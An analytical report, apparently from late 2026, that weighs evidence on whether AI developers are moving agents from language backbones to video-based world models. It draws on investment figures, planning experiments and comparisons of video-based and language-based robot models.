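There are reasons to doubt that OpenAI's account is the full explanation. The company reportedly made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its most recent quarter and was preparing to sell shares, so it needed to cut costs, and a company closing a team would rather credit a research finding than admit to saving money. Some outside evidence supports its explanation, since GPT-6 Astra outscored the best specialised robot model in a simulated test by NVIDIA. But Astra was slow and expensive. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports that Astra, working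 as an agent that writes and runs code, used 30.9 million tokens and about $36.40 for each task it completed. A simpler set-up cost $1.96 per success but took about 18.6 seconds for each decision, while specialised models took milliseconds. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University quoted in Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026), still expects robots to need small models that run on their own computers. Developers might build those from language models or video models, or train them to copy a larger model.

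Suppose an observer put the chance that OpenAI was moving its leading agents off language backbones at 10%. As a guess, the events of March might occur in 30% of cases with such a move and 40% without, which lowers the estimate to about 8%. The November decision might occur in 10% of cases with a move and 40% without, which lowers it further, to about 2%. That decision lowers the estimate more than the March events do, and it came eight months after the headlines about the end of Sora.

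The estimate for the whole industry should fall much less. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* notes that xAI and Google continued working on video while OpenAI cut back. The closure is also consistent with a change in the training-data mix, because GPT-6 Astra is in the top video band of the EU filings.

### Money as a sign

Because compute estimates are so imprecise, many observers watch investment instead. World Labs, which Fei-Fei Li co-founded, and LeCun's AMI Labs have each raised about $1 billion to work on world models. At its planned rate for 2026, OpenAI would spend that much on compute in about a week. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, or $1 billion about every nine days.

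A billion dollars can still pay for a serious test, even though the start-ups look negligible in this comparison. If a start-up spent half of it on compute at $2 per GPU-hour, and a tenth of that compute budget on a final run, the run would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is roughly what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, and about a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's training compute. A world model trained with that much compute could show whether the approach works, though probably not whether it beats the best language-based agents.

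Funding might come one to three years before a capable model, so it is one of the earlier signs, but it is also one of the easiest to inflate. Investors pay for famous founders and a fashionable term, "world model", which covers both tools for designing three-dimensional scenes and agents that plan. A second funding round after independent researchers had tested an agent would be stronger evidence than a larger first round.

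Spending by language-model companies is no better as evidence against a shift away from text. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* describes an amended filing in which Anthropic's commitments total $895.4 billion, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure. That is hundreds of times what the two start-ups raised. But the same chips can train a video model, so the commitments show how much compute Anthropic expects to use, not what type of data it will use it on.

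NVIDIA's revenue from robotics and vehicles is close to useless as an early sign of a change in training. Much of it comes from computers installed inside the machines. When a robotics company rents NVIDIA chips in a data centre to train its models, NVIDIA counts the sale of those chips as data-centre revenue. The robotics figure therefore rises when customers build more cars and robots, often years after the design decision, and it rises just as much for a robot whose model is built on a language model. NVIDIA also has an interest in presenting robotics as its next big market.

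Tesla's AI spending deserves more attention, because Tesla trains driving systems largely on camera recordings and could produce an agent trained on little text even if OpenAI and Google changed nothing. Epoch AI points out that most AI compute is probably outside the leading laboratories, so a survey limited to them would miss companies like Tesla. Spending on training chips might come a year or two before the models that use them. But Tesla's AI plans also include chips for cars and factories for robots, and only the spending on training would count. Elon Musk has also often promised self-driving cars and robots earlier than Tesla delivered them. Even the training money could go to a system that drives well but does nothing else.

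### Data purchases and hiring

Companies have to collect data before training on it, so purchases of first-person video, filmed by people wearing cameras as they work, could give six months to two years of warning. These purchases are also a more specific indicator than investment, since a company has little use for thousands of hours of video of people folding laundry unless it wants to train a model that acts.

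The amount of video a company buys is a better indicator than the price it pays. Matching 10 trillion text tokens would take about 10.8 million hours of video at the rate used earlier. If suppliers charged $20 an hour (an invented price), that would cost $216 million, which is less than 0.5% of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 and easy to miss in its accounts. Filming that much video in a year would take 5,400 people working 2,000 hours each. A company would struggle to recruit that many people to wear cameras without job advertisements, suppliers or journalists revealing it.

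Such purchases are weak evidence about the backbone. NVIDIA kept GR00T N1.7's language backbone when it added such video, and Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) describes robotics laboratories as mostly scaling their own models on their own data while using small vision-language models for commands and images. Suppliers can also exaggerate demand by advertising hours recorded instead of hours sold, or by selling the same recordings to several customers. Purchases also exclude the data companies gather themselves. Russ Tedrake, who runs the robotics company Walden Robotics, told Fortune that firms with robots already working in factories have an advantage over AI laboratories.

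Hiring is visible about as early, but it can quickly become misleading, as OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows. After closing the Sora app, the company was recruiting engineers for robot hardware, operations and machine learning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*. By November, this hiring could no longer be read as a move towards agents built on video models. OpenAI had registered a stand at that month's CoRL, a major robotics conference, but the stand was empty when Fortune's reporter visited.

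Job advertisements for roboticists are weak evidence of a shift away from text, because they cost almost nothing to post and a company can need hundreds of roboticists while using the same language model as before. Advertisements for people to pretrain the company's main model on video or robot data would be stronger evidence, especially if staff who had pretrained its text models were moving to that work.

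## Which results in world-model planning would count as milestones

A developer has a reason to give up its language backbone only if agents without one work better. Experiments can show this in a way that spending can't. Researchers have published many results on agents with world models, but some are easy to mistake for evidence of planning even though the agent never compared two possible actions.

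### One round of planning

V-JEPA 2-AC, a Meta system that controls a robot arm, is a simple example of planning in a learned model. As *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes it, the robot receives a photograph of how the scene should look at the end and then goes through these steps:

1. An encoder turns the current camera image and the goal photograph into numerical summaries.
2. The planner draws 800 candidate movements at random.
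3. The world model predicts the summary of the scene after each movement.
4. The planner scores each prediction by its distance from the goal summary.
5. It keeps the best candidates, draws a new batch around their average, and does this for ten rounds.
6. The arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new image, and the process starts again.

The planner looks for the actions that make this score as small as possible:

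score(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

Here z is the summary of the current image, s is the position of the arm, and P is the predicted summary after T actions. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the two summaries, which each contain about 360,000 numbers.

In a hypothetical example, a mug stands 10 cm from the left edge of a table and 20 cm from the front, and the goal is to move it to 30 cm from the left and 25 cm from the front. The planner tries four pushes.

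| Push (right, back) | Predicted position | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | 18, 20 | 12 + 5 = 17 |
| 16, 2 | 26, 22 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| 21, 8 | 31, 28 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| 2, 12 | 12, 32 | 18 + 7 = 25 |

The pushes that score 7 and 4 average 18.5 cm right and 5 cm back. The model predicts that this average push would leave the mug at 28.5 and 25, for a score of 1.5. If the real mug slides too far, the next camera image shows it and the planner can correct.

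Meta trained the encoder on a large video collection, then froze it and trained the predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings with no labels for the task or for success. Meta then ran ten trials of each task in each of two laboratories that don't appear in those recordings. The system moved a cup to a new place in 80% of trials and a box in 65%, while Octo, an early VLA, succeeded in 15% and 10%.

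Human help makes this less impressive. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. They also supplied two extra photographs for these tasks, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, so the robot planned short movements between stages that people had chosen.

### How errors grow with the length of a plan

To look several steps ahead, a world model has to use its own predictions as input, so any mistake carries over into the next prediction. Suppose each prediction adds an error e, and existing errors grow by a factor g at every step. After T steps the total is:

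error = e × (g^T − 1) ÷ (g − 1)

If e is 1 mm and g is 1.1, the error is 16 mm after 10 steps, 98 mm after 25 and about 1.2 metres after 50. The number of possible plans also grows quickly. With five options at each step, there are about 10 million possible 10-step plans and 95 trillion 20-step plans.

Frequent replanning corrects many errors, but it doesn't help when the benefit of a good first move comes only later. To move a cup, the gripper must first go to the cup, even if that takes the gripper further from its position in the goal photograph. A planner that looks only one step ahead can send the empty gripper straight to the destination.

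*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) presents HWM, which adds a second world model with a coarser timescale. This model predicts the result of a whole sequence of movements, and those predictions are used to choose intermediate goals. A detailed model like that of V-JEPA 2-AC then plans the movements towards the nearest intermediate goal. Given a single photograph of the final goal, the two-level planner moved a cup in 70% of trials and a box in 60%. The one-level planner never succeeded with either.

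Each figure comes from 50 trials, with ten set-ups each run five times. Results within a set-up were very consistent, so the trials are closer to ten independent tests than to 50.

The researchers also tested the method in Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. The table shows success rates as the start and the goal get further apart.

| Steps between start and goal | One-level planner | Two-level planner |
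|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 89% |
| 50 | 55% | 78% |
| 75 | 17% | 61% |

When the distance tripled, the one-level planner's success rate fell by four-fifths and the two-level planner's by about a third. The two-level planner also needed as little as a third of the planning compute. In simulated mazes with layouts that were not in the training data, it solved 83% of the longest routes, compared with 44% for a one-level planner.

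Two later systems extend the idea. *FF-JEPA* (2026) removes the need for a goal photograph by learning intermediate goals from unlabelled demonstrations, though its results are preliminary and come only from Push-T. *H-JEPA* (2026) trains the whole hierarchy together and again beats one-level planning with less compute. Its robot results come from recorded video, so nobody has yet shown that it can control a real arm.

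### Why realistic video is not enough

A video generator can produce convincing footage and still be useless for planning. Meta tested this with Cosmos, a video model trained on 20 million hours of video. It trained Cosmos further on the same robot dataset as its own world model, then used Cosmos in that model's place.

| | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% |
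| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Move a cup to a new place | 80% | 0% |
| Move a box to a new place | 50% | 0% |
| Computing time per action | 16 seconds | 4 minutes |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cosmos, which was so slow that the researchers gave it 80 candidates a round instead of 800. To their knowledge, this was also the first reported attempt to control a robot with a Cosmos model. But a robot has to plan in the time available, so slowness is a fault in a planning model even if its predictions are good.

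A second kind of failure is getting cause and effect wrong. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) had a person attempt 16 tasks inside several learned simulations of the video game Minecraft. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4 (their own model), five in the larger version of Oasis, and none in Lucid. After the player placed a few blocks in Oasis, the model soon filled the scene with large structures the player hadn't built.

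Given footage of a Minecraft player placing three blocks, a video model may generate a finished house. This can look realistic because players often go on to build something large, but it shows what players usually do next, not what this player's actions would cause. A planner using such a model would conclude that placing three blocks is enough to get a house. A better test than realism is to start from one image, change only the action, and check whether the prediction changes as the real scene would.

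Google DeepMind's Genie 3 is much better at rendering worlds than at letting agents act in them. It turns a text prompt into a world that a user can explore in real time at 24 frames a second. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that these worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of up to about one minute. They also acknowledge that agents can perform only a limited range of actions. According to Hafner and colleagues, the model accepts camera movements and a single "interact" button, which is too little to test most physical tasks.

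### Practising inside a world model

An agent can also practise inside a world model. Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft this way, without playing the real game during training. Training began with a world model, learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play that included the players' mouse and keyboard actions. The next stage added a policy to choose actions and a reward model to predict success. Finally, the policy practised inside the world model by reinforcement learning.

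The hardest task was finding a diamond in Minecraft, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Dreamer 4 found one in 0.7% of 1,000 games that each lasted an hour. It made an iron pickaxe, a necessary earlier step, in 29% of games, compared with 11% for a vision-language-action model (VLA) that the researchers built from Google's Gemma 3 and trained on the same recordings. VPT, an older agent trained on 270,000 hours of YouTube video, rarely got beyond making sticks.

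An earlier agent, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), had already found diamonds in Minecraft, but it learned by playing the game for 100 million steps. Learning from recordings matters more for robots, since an untrained robot can break things while it practises.

Dreamer 4 is a text-light agent, and its comparison with Gemma 3 bears directly on the choice of backbone. Even before any practice, a policy built on the video model outperformed one built on Gemma 3. However, the video model had learned only from Minecraft, while Gemma 3 had learned from general text and images, so the result may show the value of specialised training more than the value of video. The researchers also gave Dreamer 4 a fixed sequence of subtasks leading to the diamond, so it didn't have to work out the order itself.

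The world model needed few recorded actions, which may prove more important than the diamonds. When the researchers supplied the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model got 85% to 100% of the benefit of having them all, depending on the measure. Actions recorded in one part of the game also helped it predict the effects of actions in two very different parts, though it had seen those parts only in video without them. Tong and colleagues' navigation model similarly needed actions for only a small share of its recordings.

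Google DeepMind has had SIMA 2, an agent for three-dimensional worlds, practise inside Genie 3. In *SIMA 2* (2025), a Gemini model scored the agent's attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on the scored attempts. After practising in city scenes, it improved on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most test tasks, which were set in natural scenes it had not practised in.

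These were mostly navigation tasks, and the judge came from the same family of models as the agent. SIMA 2 is built from Gemini, so the experiment is evidence that world models can help language-based agents.

### Whether a robot needs to predict while it acts

In September 2026, *RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested planning with generated futures on a real two-armed robot. A world-action model called Cosmos3-Edge proposed four short sequences of movements and predicted what would follow each one. A second model, also called RynnValue, estimated how many seconds of work would remain after each sequence, and the robot took the one with the least time left.

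Choosing among the four candidates raised the success rate from 67.5% to 80.0% on two tasks, putting bread in a basket and serving a steak with a spatula. With 20 trials per task, that is a rise from 27 to 32 successes out of 40, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in five. A different scoring model raised the rate to only 72.5%, which suggests that the quality of the scoring model matters as well as the number of candidates, though the gap between the two scoring models is even smaller.

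RynnValue, which makes the final choice, was built on a vision-language model and takes the task as a sentence. The combined system is therefore not a text-light agent, even though its predictions come from a video backbone. This is fairly good for oversight, because the instruction, the four options and their scores can all be recorded.

Other work casts doubt on whether robots need such predictions. *Fast-WAM* (2026) describes a world-action model that learns to predict video during training but skips this step when it runs. It did about as well as versions that predicted future video before acting. Removing video prediction from training hurt performance much more than skipping it at run time. This evidence suggests that video prediction helps mainly through what the model learns in training, and that the robot can then react directly to what it sees.

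That conclusion holds less well in unfamiliar conditions. *iWAM* (November 2026) finds that on familiar tasks, Fast-WAM matches a model that generates the future first, but it falls well behind that model in new tasks and environments.

Better training may close part of this gap. *MT-WAM* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) kept Fast-WAM's design but also trained the model to predict how points in the image would move and what objects would look like to another vision system. Success on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test with altered conditions, rose from about 50% to 73.7%, still without predicting future video at run time. On another test with randomised scenes, success rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, a large gain but still a poor result.

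The table separates the ways in which these systems use a world model.

| Use of the world model | Example | Compares outcomes before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from video prediction | Fast-WAM | No |
| Practising in predicted worlds | Dreamer 4, SIMA 2 | No |
| Imagining one future, then acting | The model that *iWAM* compares with Fast-WAM | No |
| Choosing among several futures | V-JEPA 2-AC, HWM, Cosmos3-Edge with RynnValue | Yes |

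Only the last row describes planning in a learned model. A shift away from text could happen through any of the four, so a lack of progress in planning would not rule it out. If developers settle on designs like Fast-WAM, overseers would lose the generated video that might have replaced a written plan.

### Five milestones and their pass marks

A result should count as a milestone only if the part that chooses actions isn't built on a language model and no language model picked the winning plan. It should also rest on at least 100 independent trials. Eight successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 97%, while 80 in 100 narrow the range to between 71% and 87%. A second group should be able to repeat the result.

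The pass marks below are judgements, chosen so that a system which met them would give developers a practical reason to change course.

| Milestone | Pass mark | Closest result by late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer horizons | 50% success on tasks that take a person 20 minutes, given only the final goal | Dreamer 4: 0.7% for diamonds, with the subtasks supplied | Far off |
| Unseen environments | In 20 new places, at least 80% of the success rate in familiar ones | HWM in 20 new mazes; V-JEPA 2-AC in two new laboratories | Partly met in simulation |
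| Beating a reactive policy | Higher success on unfamiliar tasks with the same data, training compute and computing time per action | The model that predicts first in *iWAM*, which uses more compute per action | Not shown |
| Goals without language | 70% success when the goal is shown in a different place from the one where the robot works | HWM: 60% to 70% with a photograph of the same scene | Easier version met |
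| Tasks where language agents lead | One of the three best agents on a named general test | None of the systems above | Not met |

These milestones need not arrive in this order. The third will probably be the best indicator of what developers do next. A *reactive policy* maps observations directly to actions, which usually takes little compute. V-JEPA 2-AC makes 8,000 predictions for each movement, using a 0.3-billion-parameter predictor. If the compute per prediction is proportional to the number of parameters, the same compute would run a 3-billion-parameter reactive policy about 800 times. A company could instead use that compute to run a larger reactive policy or to let a language model reason for longer.

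HWM beats one-level planners at equal compute, but no published comparison has given it the same computing time as a reactive robot policy. Its success rate on the cup task was almost the same as π0.5's, although the π models were trained on about 77 times as much data.

Researchers are partly moving toward stating goals in language. A photograph can show where a mug should go, but it can't easily express "don't wake the baby". *V-JEPA 2* suggests that language may be a more natural way to give robots goals, and *H-JEPA* lists goals in words as a direction for further work. Such goals wouldn't stop training from shifting away from text, but they would let an overseer read what someone had asked the agent to do.

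### The contrary evidence from ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a test that seemed well suited to world models, provides some of the strongest evidence against an early shift. Released by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, it consists of small games on coloured grids without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the aim by acting and watching what happens. People can solve all of the games. The best score for a leading AI model at release was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to a revised version of the foundation's paper.

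The foundation measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, which produces only text, in September. In March, before these results, an observer could reasonably have argued that models trained on text couldn't learn how an unfamiliar world works. Both scores come from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, so they are the ones to compare over time. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day as its standard result with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

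The gap between Astra's two scores suggests that much of its remaining difficulty was in keeping track of what had happened, which developers can improve without a video backbone. It is unclear from the scores how the model solved the games. It may have formed something like a world model internally, reasoned about the rules in words, or done both. Either way, a developer who wanted an agent that could learn new environments would have had less reason to start from video in September than in March.

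The test leaves out much of what video-based agents are meant to do. Its games wait for the player to move, and their grids of colours are easy to write down as text. A robot catching a slipping plate has to react in real time to a scene that is hard to put into text. In late 2025, *SIMA 2* reported that Gemini models without special training succeeded on only 3.2% to 7.0% of tasks in its video games, even after considerable work on the prompts, and said this suggests that skilled action doesn't emerge from pretraining on language and images. That conclusion looks doubtful for newer models because Astra can control robots, though it is still slow at it.

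As a guess, a rise this fast might occur in 25% of cases where leading developers were moving away from language backbones and 50% of cases where they were not. That would lower a 10% estimate of such a shift to about 5%. The rise should not count in full alongside OpenAI's November decision to stop building robot controllers from video models, because both reflect the same model's abilities. The estimate should fall less for robots that must react within a fraction of a second, because slow language models are weakest there and a small controller that relies little on text could still perform better.

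## Comparing robot agents built on video models with those built on language models

Robotics is the best place to compare video and language backbones, because developers build robots on both and often test them on the same tasks. Supporters of world-action models (WAMs) argue that a video backbone has already learned how objects move, so a robot built on one needs fewer recordings of robots at work. The comparisons published by late 2026 gave this claim some support, but their results differed on which backbone makes the better robot.

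### How π0.5 and DreamZero turn images into movements

π0.5, the vision-language-action model (VLA) from Physical Intelligence, starts from PaliGemma, a three-billion-parameter model that learned from images and text. A second network, called the *action expert*, produces the movements. Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *VLANeXt Family*, describe the connection between the two as tight, because the action expert reads PaliGemma's internal state layer by layer. Physical Intelligence trained the system on varied robot recordings and web data. When π0.5 runs, camera images and an instruction go in, and a *chunk* of 50 small movements comes out.

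*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes DreamZero, a robot agent built on the video generator Wan2.1-14B. A single network predicts both the next stretch of video and the movements that go with it, without a separate action expert.

Other WAMs do have an action expert, which reads the video network much as π0.5's reads PaliGemma. *OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs on simulated two-armed robots. The version with a separate action expert succeeded in 92.4% of attempts, compared with 85.5% for the one with a single shared network. When the action expert was prevented from reading the video network, its success rate fell to about 87%, so the video model was helping it choose movements.

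Many VLAs and WAMs produce movements by *flow matching*, which turns random numbers into actions in small steps. During training, the developer mixes a correct action a with random noise ε:

mixture = t × a + (1 − t) × ε

Here t runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the correct action). The network receives a mixture of the noise ε and the correct action a, and learns to predict a − ε, the change from the noise to the action. Suppose the correct movement is 10 cm to the right and the noise is −2 cm. Halfway along, the mixture is 4 cm and the network should predict 12 cm. When the robot runs, it might start from noise of −2 cm and add ten steps of 1.2 cm each to reach 10 cm.

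A WAM learns to predict video frames in the same way, so its training minimises two errors at once:

total error = video weight × video error + action weight × action error

### Why a video backbone might need less robot data

In the notation used earlier, a WAM learns the probability of future frames O and actions A, given sensor readings o and an instruction ℓ. This probability can be split in two:

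p(O, A | o, ℓ) = p(O | o, ℓ) × p(A | O, o, ℓ)

The first factor describes what will happen next, and the second describes which movements would bring it about. Any video of someone washing dishes can help a model learn the first factor. Only the second needs recordings that include the robot's movements, and it may be easier to learn. If the model has already predicted that a mug will end up in the sink, it only has to infer the arm movements that would put it there.

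*Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and adds that VLA backbones learn mostly from still images with text. A VLA therefore has to learn about motion from robot data, which is scarce.

Developers of WAMs already use much more video than action data. NVIDIA trained Cosmos 3 on 348 million videos of real-world motion and 8 million action samples, according to the company's *Beyond VLAs*. About 1,400 of the 6,400 hours in OpenWAM-α's training data show people working with their hands, filmed from their own viewpoint. These recordings contain no robot actions, so Wang and colleagues used them to train only the video part of the model.

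They also tested whether human video can substitute for robot recordings. They pretrained one model on 600 hours of robot data, and for others they replaced 350 of those hours with human video. The robot-only model did best in the kind of scene used for its final training, but the models trained on both did better in scenes with unfamiliar lighting, clutter and backgrounds.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) can also learn from videos of people. VLA-JEPA keeps its language backbone but also learns to predict what will happen next in such videos. The data argument therefore supports training on video more clearly than it supports using a video backbone.

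### What the simulated comparisons found

Zhang and colleagues tested how well robots perform when a task they know changes slightly. They varied the camera angle, the arm's starting position, the lighting, the background, the image quality, the clutter on the table and the wording of the instruction, so that "Click the bell" became "Press down on the service bell". The table shows success rates on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a simulated test for two-armed robots that the team built from an existing one.

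| Model | Type | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | WAM | 92.1% | 74.2% | 81% |
| MOTUS | Hybrid | 87.0% | 71.5% | 82% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 78.4% | 58.6% | 75% |
| X-VLA | VLA | 65.6% | 53.1% | 81% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that WAMs are robust, but their results are better evidence that LingBot-VA had learned the original tasks well than that video backbones cope better with change. LingBot-VA was already 13.7 points ahead of π0.5 on the original tasks, and the changes widened its lead only to 15.6 points. X-VLA, which has a language backbone, kept as large a share of its original success rate as LingBot-VA did.

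LIBERO-Plus makes the same kinds of change to tasks for a single simulated arm. Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) used it in *Faster-WAM* to compare their own WAM with several others, and the other studies also report scores on it. The third column of the table shows whether each model was trained on robot data beyond the standard LIBERO recordings.

| Model | Type | Extra robot data | Success | Reported by |
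|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotManip | VLA | Yes | 89.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| π0.5 | VLA | Yes | 85.7% | Ma and colleagues |
| VLANeXt | VLA | No | 83.9% | Wu and colleagues |
| ABot-M0.5 | WAM | Yes | 83.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| Cosmos-Policy | WAM | No | 82.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Faster-WAM | WAM | No | 78.3% | Ma and colleagues |
| StarVLA | VLA | No | 74.1% | Wang and colleagues |
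| LingBot-VA | WAM | Yes | 69.5% | Ma and colleagues |
| OpenWAM-α | WAM | Yes | 69.2% | Wang and colleagues |
| Fast-WAM | WAM | No | 51.5% | Ma and colleagues |

The three highest scores belong to VLAs. LingBot-VA, which beat π0.5 by almost 16 points on the two-armed test, is 16 points behind it here. Cosmos-Policy and Faster-WAM came fairly close to π0.5 without its extra robot data, but VLANeXt scored higher than both with a language backbone and no extra robot data. These scores therefore don't clearly support the claim that video backbones need less robot data. VLANeXt did have a small advantage, because its developers trained a separate model for each of the four groups of tasks, while Faster-WAM used one model for all four.

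Ma and colleagues copied the π0.5 figure from the study by Zhang and colleagues, and the two papers have five authors in common, so the figure's two appearances count as one measurement.

Fast-WAM and Faster-WAM start from the same video generator, but their scores differ by 26.8 points. Faster-WAM has a much smaller action expert, with a single layer, which receives information about the instruction and the arm's position only through the video network. Ma and colleagues suspect that a large action expert memorises the limited robot recordings. The gap between these two WAMs is several times the gap between the best VLA and the best WAM in the table, so testing one model from each family gives only weak evidence about how the families compare.

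Wang and colleagues nevertheless see a pattern in which WAMs do better on tasks and scenes like those in training, while VLAs do better in unfamiliar ones. In their cleanest comparison, between Fast-WAM and StarVLA, neither model had extra robot data. Fast-WAM did better on the standard tasks, and StarVLA did much better on LIBERO-Plus. Wang and colleagues suggest that learning to predict video gives a WAM more to learn from, but that errors build up in its long predictions when the surroundings are new. This explanation doesn't fit Fast-WAM very well, since it makes no video predictions when it runs. Faster-WAM also makes none, and it scored higher than StarVLA.

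Wu and colleagues' VLANeXt study tested the backbone most directly by replacing the robot's language backbone with the Wan2.2-5B video generator while keeping most of the robot's design the same.

| Backbone | Training objective | Success on LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Language, 2 billion parameters | Actions | 97.4% |
| Language, 4 billion | Actions | 98.4% |
| Language, 8 billion | Actions | 97.7% |
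| Video, 5 billion | Actions | 95.6% |
| Video, 5 billion | Actions and future video | 98.2% |

When trained only to predict actions, the video backbone did worse than all three language backbones. Training it to predict video as well brought it level with them. If this holds elsewhere, a developer can't gain much just by swapping in a video generator, and also has to keep training it on video. But the test used only the standard LIBERO tasks, which all these models nearly always complete, and not LIBERO-Plus, where a difference would have been easier to see.

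Success rates can also miss differences in behaviour. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) finds that WAMs often disturb irrelevant objects less than VLAs do in simulation, but it doesn't establish that video prediction is the cause.

### Contradictory results on real robots

OpenWAM-α did badly in unfamiliar simulated scenes but outperformed π0.5 on real robots. Wang and colleagues tested each model on a Franka arm, a common research robot, with 20 attempts at each of six tasks, such as stacking blocks, putting objects in a drawer and hanging up a cup. OpenWAM-α succeeded in 99 of 120 attempts, LingBot-VA in 93 and π0.5 in 66. On RoboDojo, a standard set of 18 real tasks for three types of two-armed robot, OpenWAM-α succeeded in 24.4% of attempts and π0.5 in 12.8%. OpenWAM-α also did better than π0.5 with a robot hand it had not encountered in pretraining, including when the researchers varied the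 conditions.

Ma and colleagues also used a Franka arm, with four tasks and 100 demonstrations of each. π0.5 had the highest average success rate at 86.3%, followed by Faster-WAM at 81.3%, Fast-WAM at 80.0% and LingBot-VA at only 52.5%. π0.5 and Faster-WAM differed by four attempts out of 80, which could easily be chance. Faster-WAM had no robot pretraining, so its result is some of the best evidence from real robots that a video backbone can reduce the amount of robot data needed. The evidence would be stronger if the test had included a VLA without robot pretraining.

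LingBot-VA beat π0.5 by 22 points in one of the two studies and lost to it by 34 in the other. The choice of tasks explains part of the difference. In the second study, LingBot-VA nearly always succeeded at picking up and placing objects, but it succeeded in only one attempt in ten at pushing a T-shaped block into position and at arranging a dish and utensils. Each team also trained the competing models for its own tasks, and a team usually knows how to tune its own model better than someone else's.

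DreamZero's developers make the boldest claim, reporting that it generalises to new tasks and environments more than twice as well as leading VLAs on real robots. NVIDIA also says that WAMs adapt to a new robot body with fewer demonstrations, but it has a commercial interest in both results through GR00T N2. Zhang and colleagues left DreamZero out of their tests because it needed retraining, which was too expensive, and took more than 15 minutes to warm up before each run.

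RoboArena was designed to avoid some of these problems. Evaluators at several universities use the same type of robot arm but choose their own tasks and surroundings, so developers can't tune a model for those tasks in advance. To prevent favouritism, the evaluators run two models on a task without knowing which is which, then record how far each got and which they preferred. The ranking combines many of these comparisons, much as a chess rating combines the results of games. But the ranking doesn't separate the effect of the backbone from that of the training data. A WAM at the top might have learned from more robot recordings than the VLA below it.

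### How to judge a claimed win

A better result for one backbone means more if both models were trained on the same robot data, because more data should improve performance whatever the backbone. The models should also have had similar training compute and similar computing time per movement. The tasks should be new to both, since a model can do well on a familiar task by memorising it. The tests should use real robots, because objects slip and cameras shake in the real world. People with no stake in either model should run the tests.

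LingBot-VA's win over π0.5 on the simulated two-armed test fails most of these checks. The two models were trained on different robot data before the final stage of training, so nobody can tell how much of the difference in performance came from the backbone. Zhang and colleagues ran that final stage themselves for π0.5 but used LingBot-VA as released.

Their computing times were very different. LingBot-VA took 5.23 seconds to produce 32 movements, while π0.5 took 0.063 seconds to produce 50:

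- LingBot-VA: 5,230 ms ÷ 32 ≈ 163 ms per movement
- π0.5: 63 ms ÷ 50 ≈ 1.3 ms per movement

LingBot-VA therefore took about 130 times as long per movement. A faster setting for real robots would reduce this to about 12 times, but the 74.2% score came from the slower setting.

The tasks were altered versions of tasks in the training data, and they were all simulated. The testers had built neither model, which makes the results more credible, although they did design the benchmark. The results show only that LingBot-VA, given far more computing time, did better at variations on tasks it had been trained on.

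The other comparisons pass some checks and fail others.

| Comparison | Result | Equal robot data | Similar compute | New tasks | Real robots | Independent testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, two arms | LingBot-VA beats π0.5 | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Wu and colleagues, backbone swap | Near tie | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues, Franka arm | OpenWAM-α beats π0.5 | No | No | No | Yes | No |
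| Ma and colleagues, Franka arm | π0.5 slightly ahead of Faster-WAM | No | Only when running | No | Yes | No |

The result from Ma and colleagues deserves a little more trust than the table suggests, because they published a comparison that their own model lost. DreamZero's claim is about new tasks on real robots, so it passes two checks that most of the other claims fail. However, its developers made the comparison themselves.

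Another announced WAM win is very weak evidence of a shift away from text unless the result passes all five checks, because developers on both sides publish their wins regardless of what the rest of the industry is doing.

### How text-light the video-based robots are

Most of these WAMs still depend on text in some way. OpenWAM-α uses umT5, a network trained on text, to convert each instruction into a list of numbers for both its video part and its action expert. The human videos in its training data had written descriptions, and Wang and colleagues discarded recordings whose descriptions were missing or invalid. The model's video generator also learned to produce clips from text prompts.

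OpenWAM-α still meets the definition of a text-light agent. Most of its training data was video and robot recordings, and neither the video network nor the action expert came from a language model. The text network, umT5, only encodes the instruction. The software can do this once per task and reuse the result, so umT5 need not run while the robot chooses its movements.

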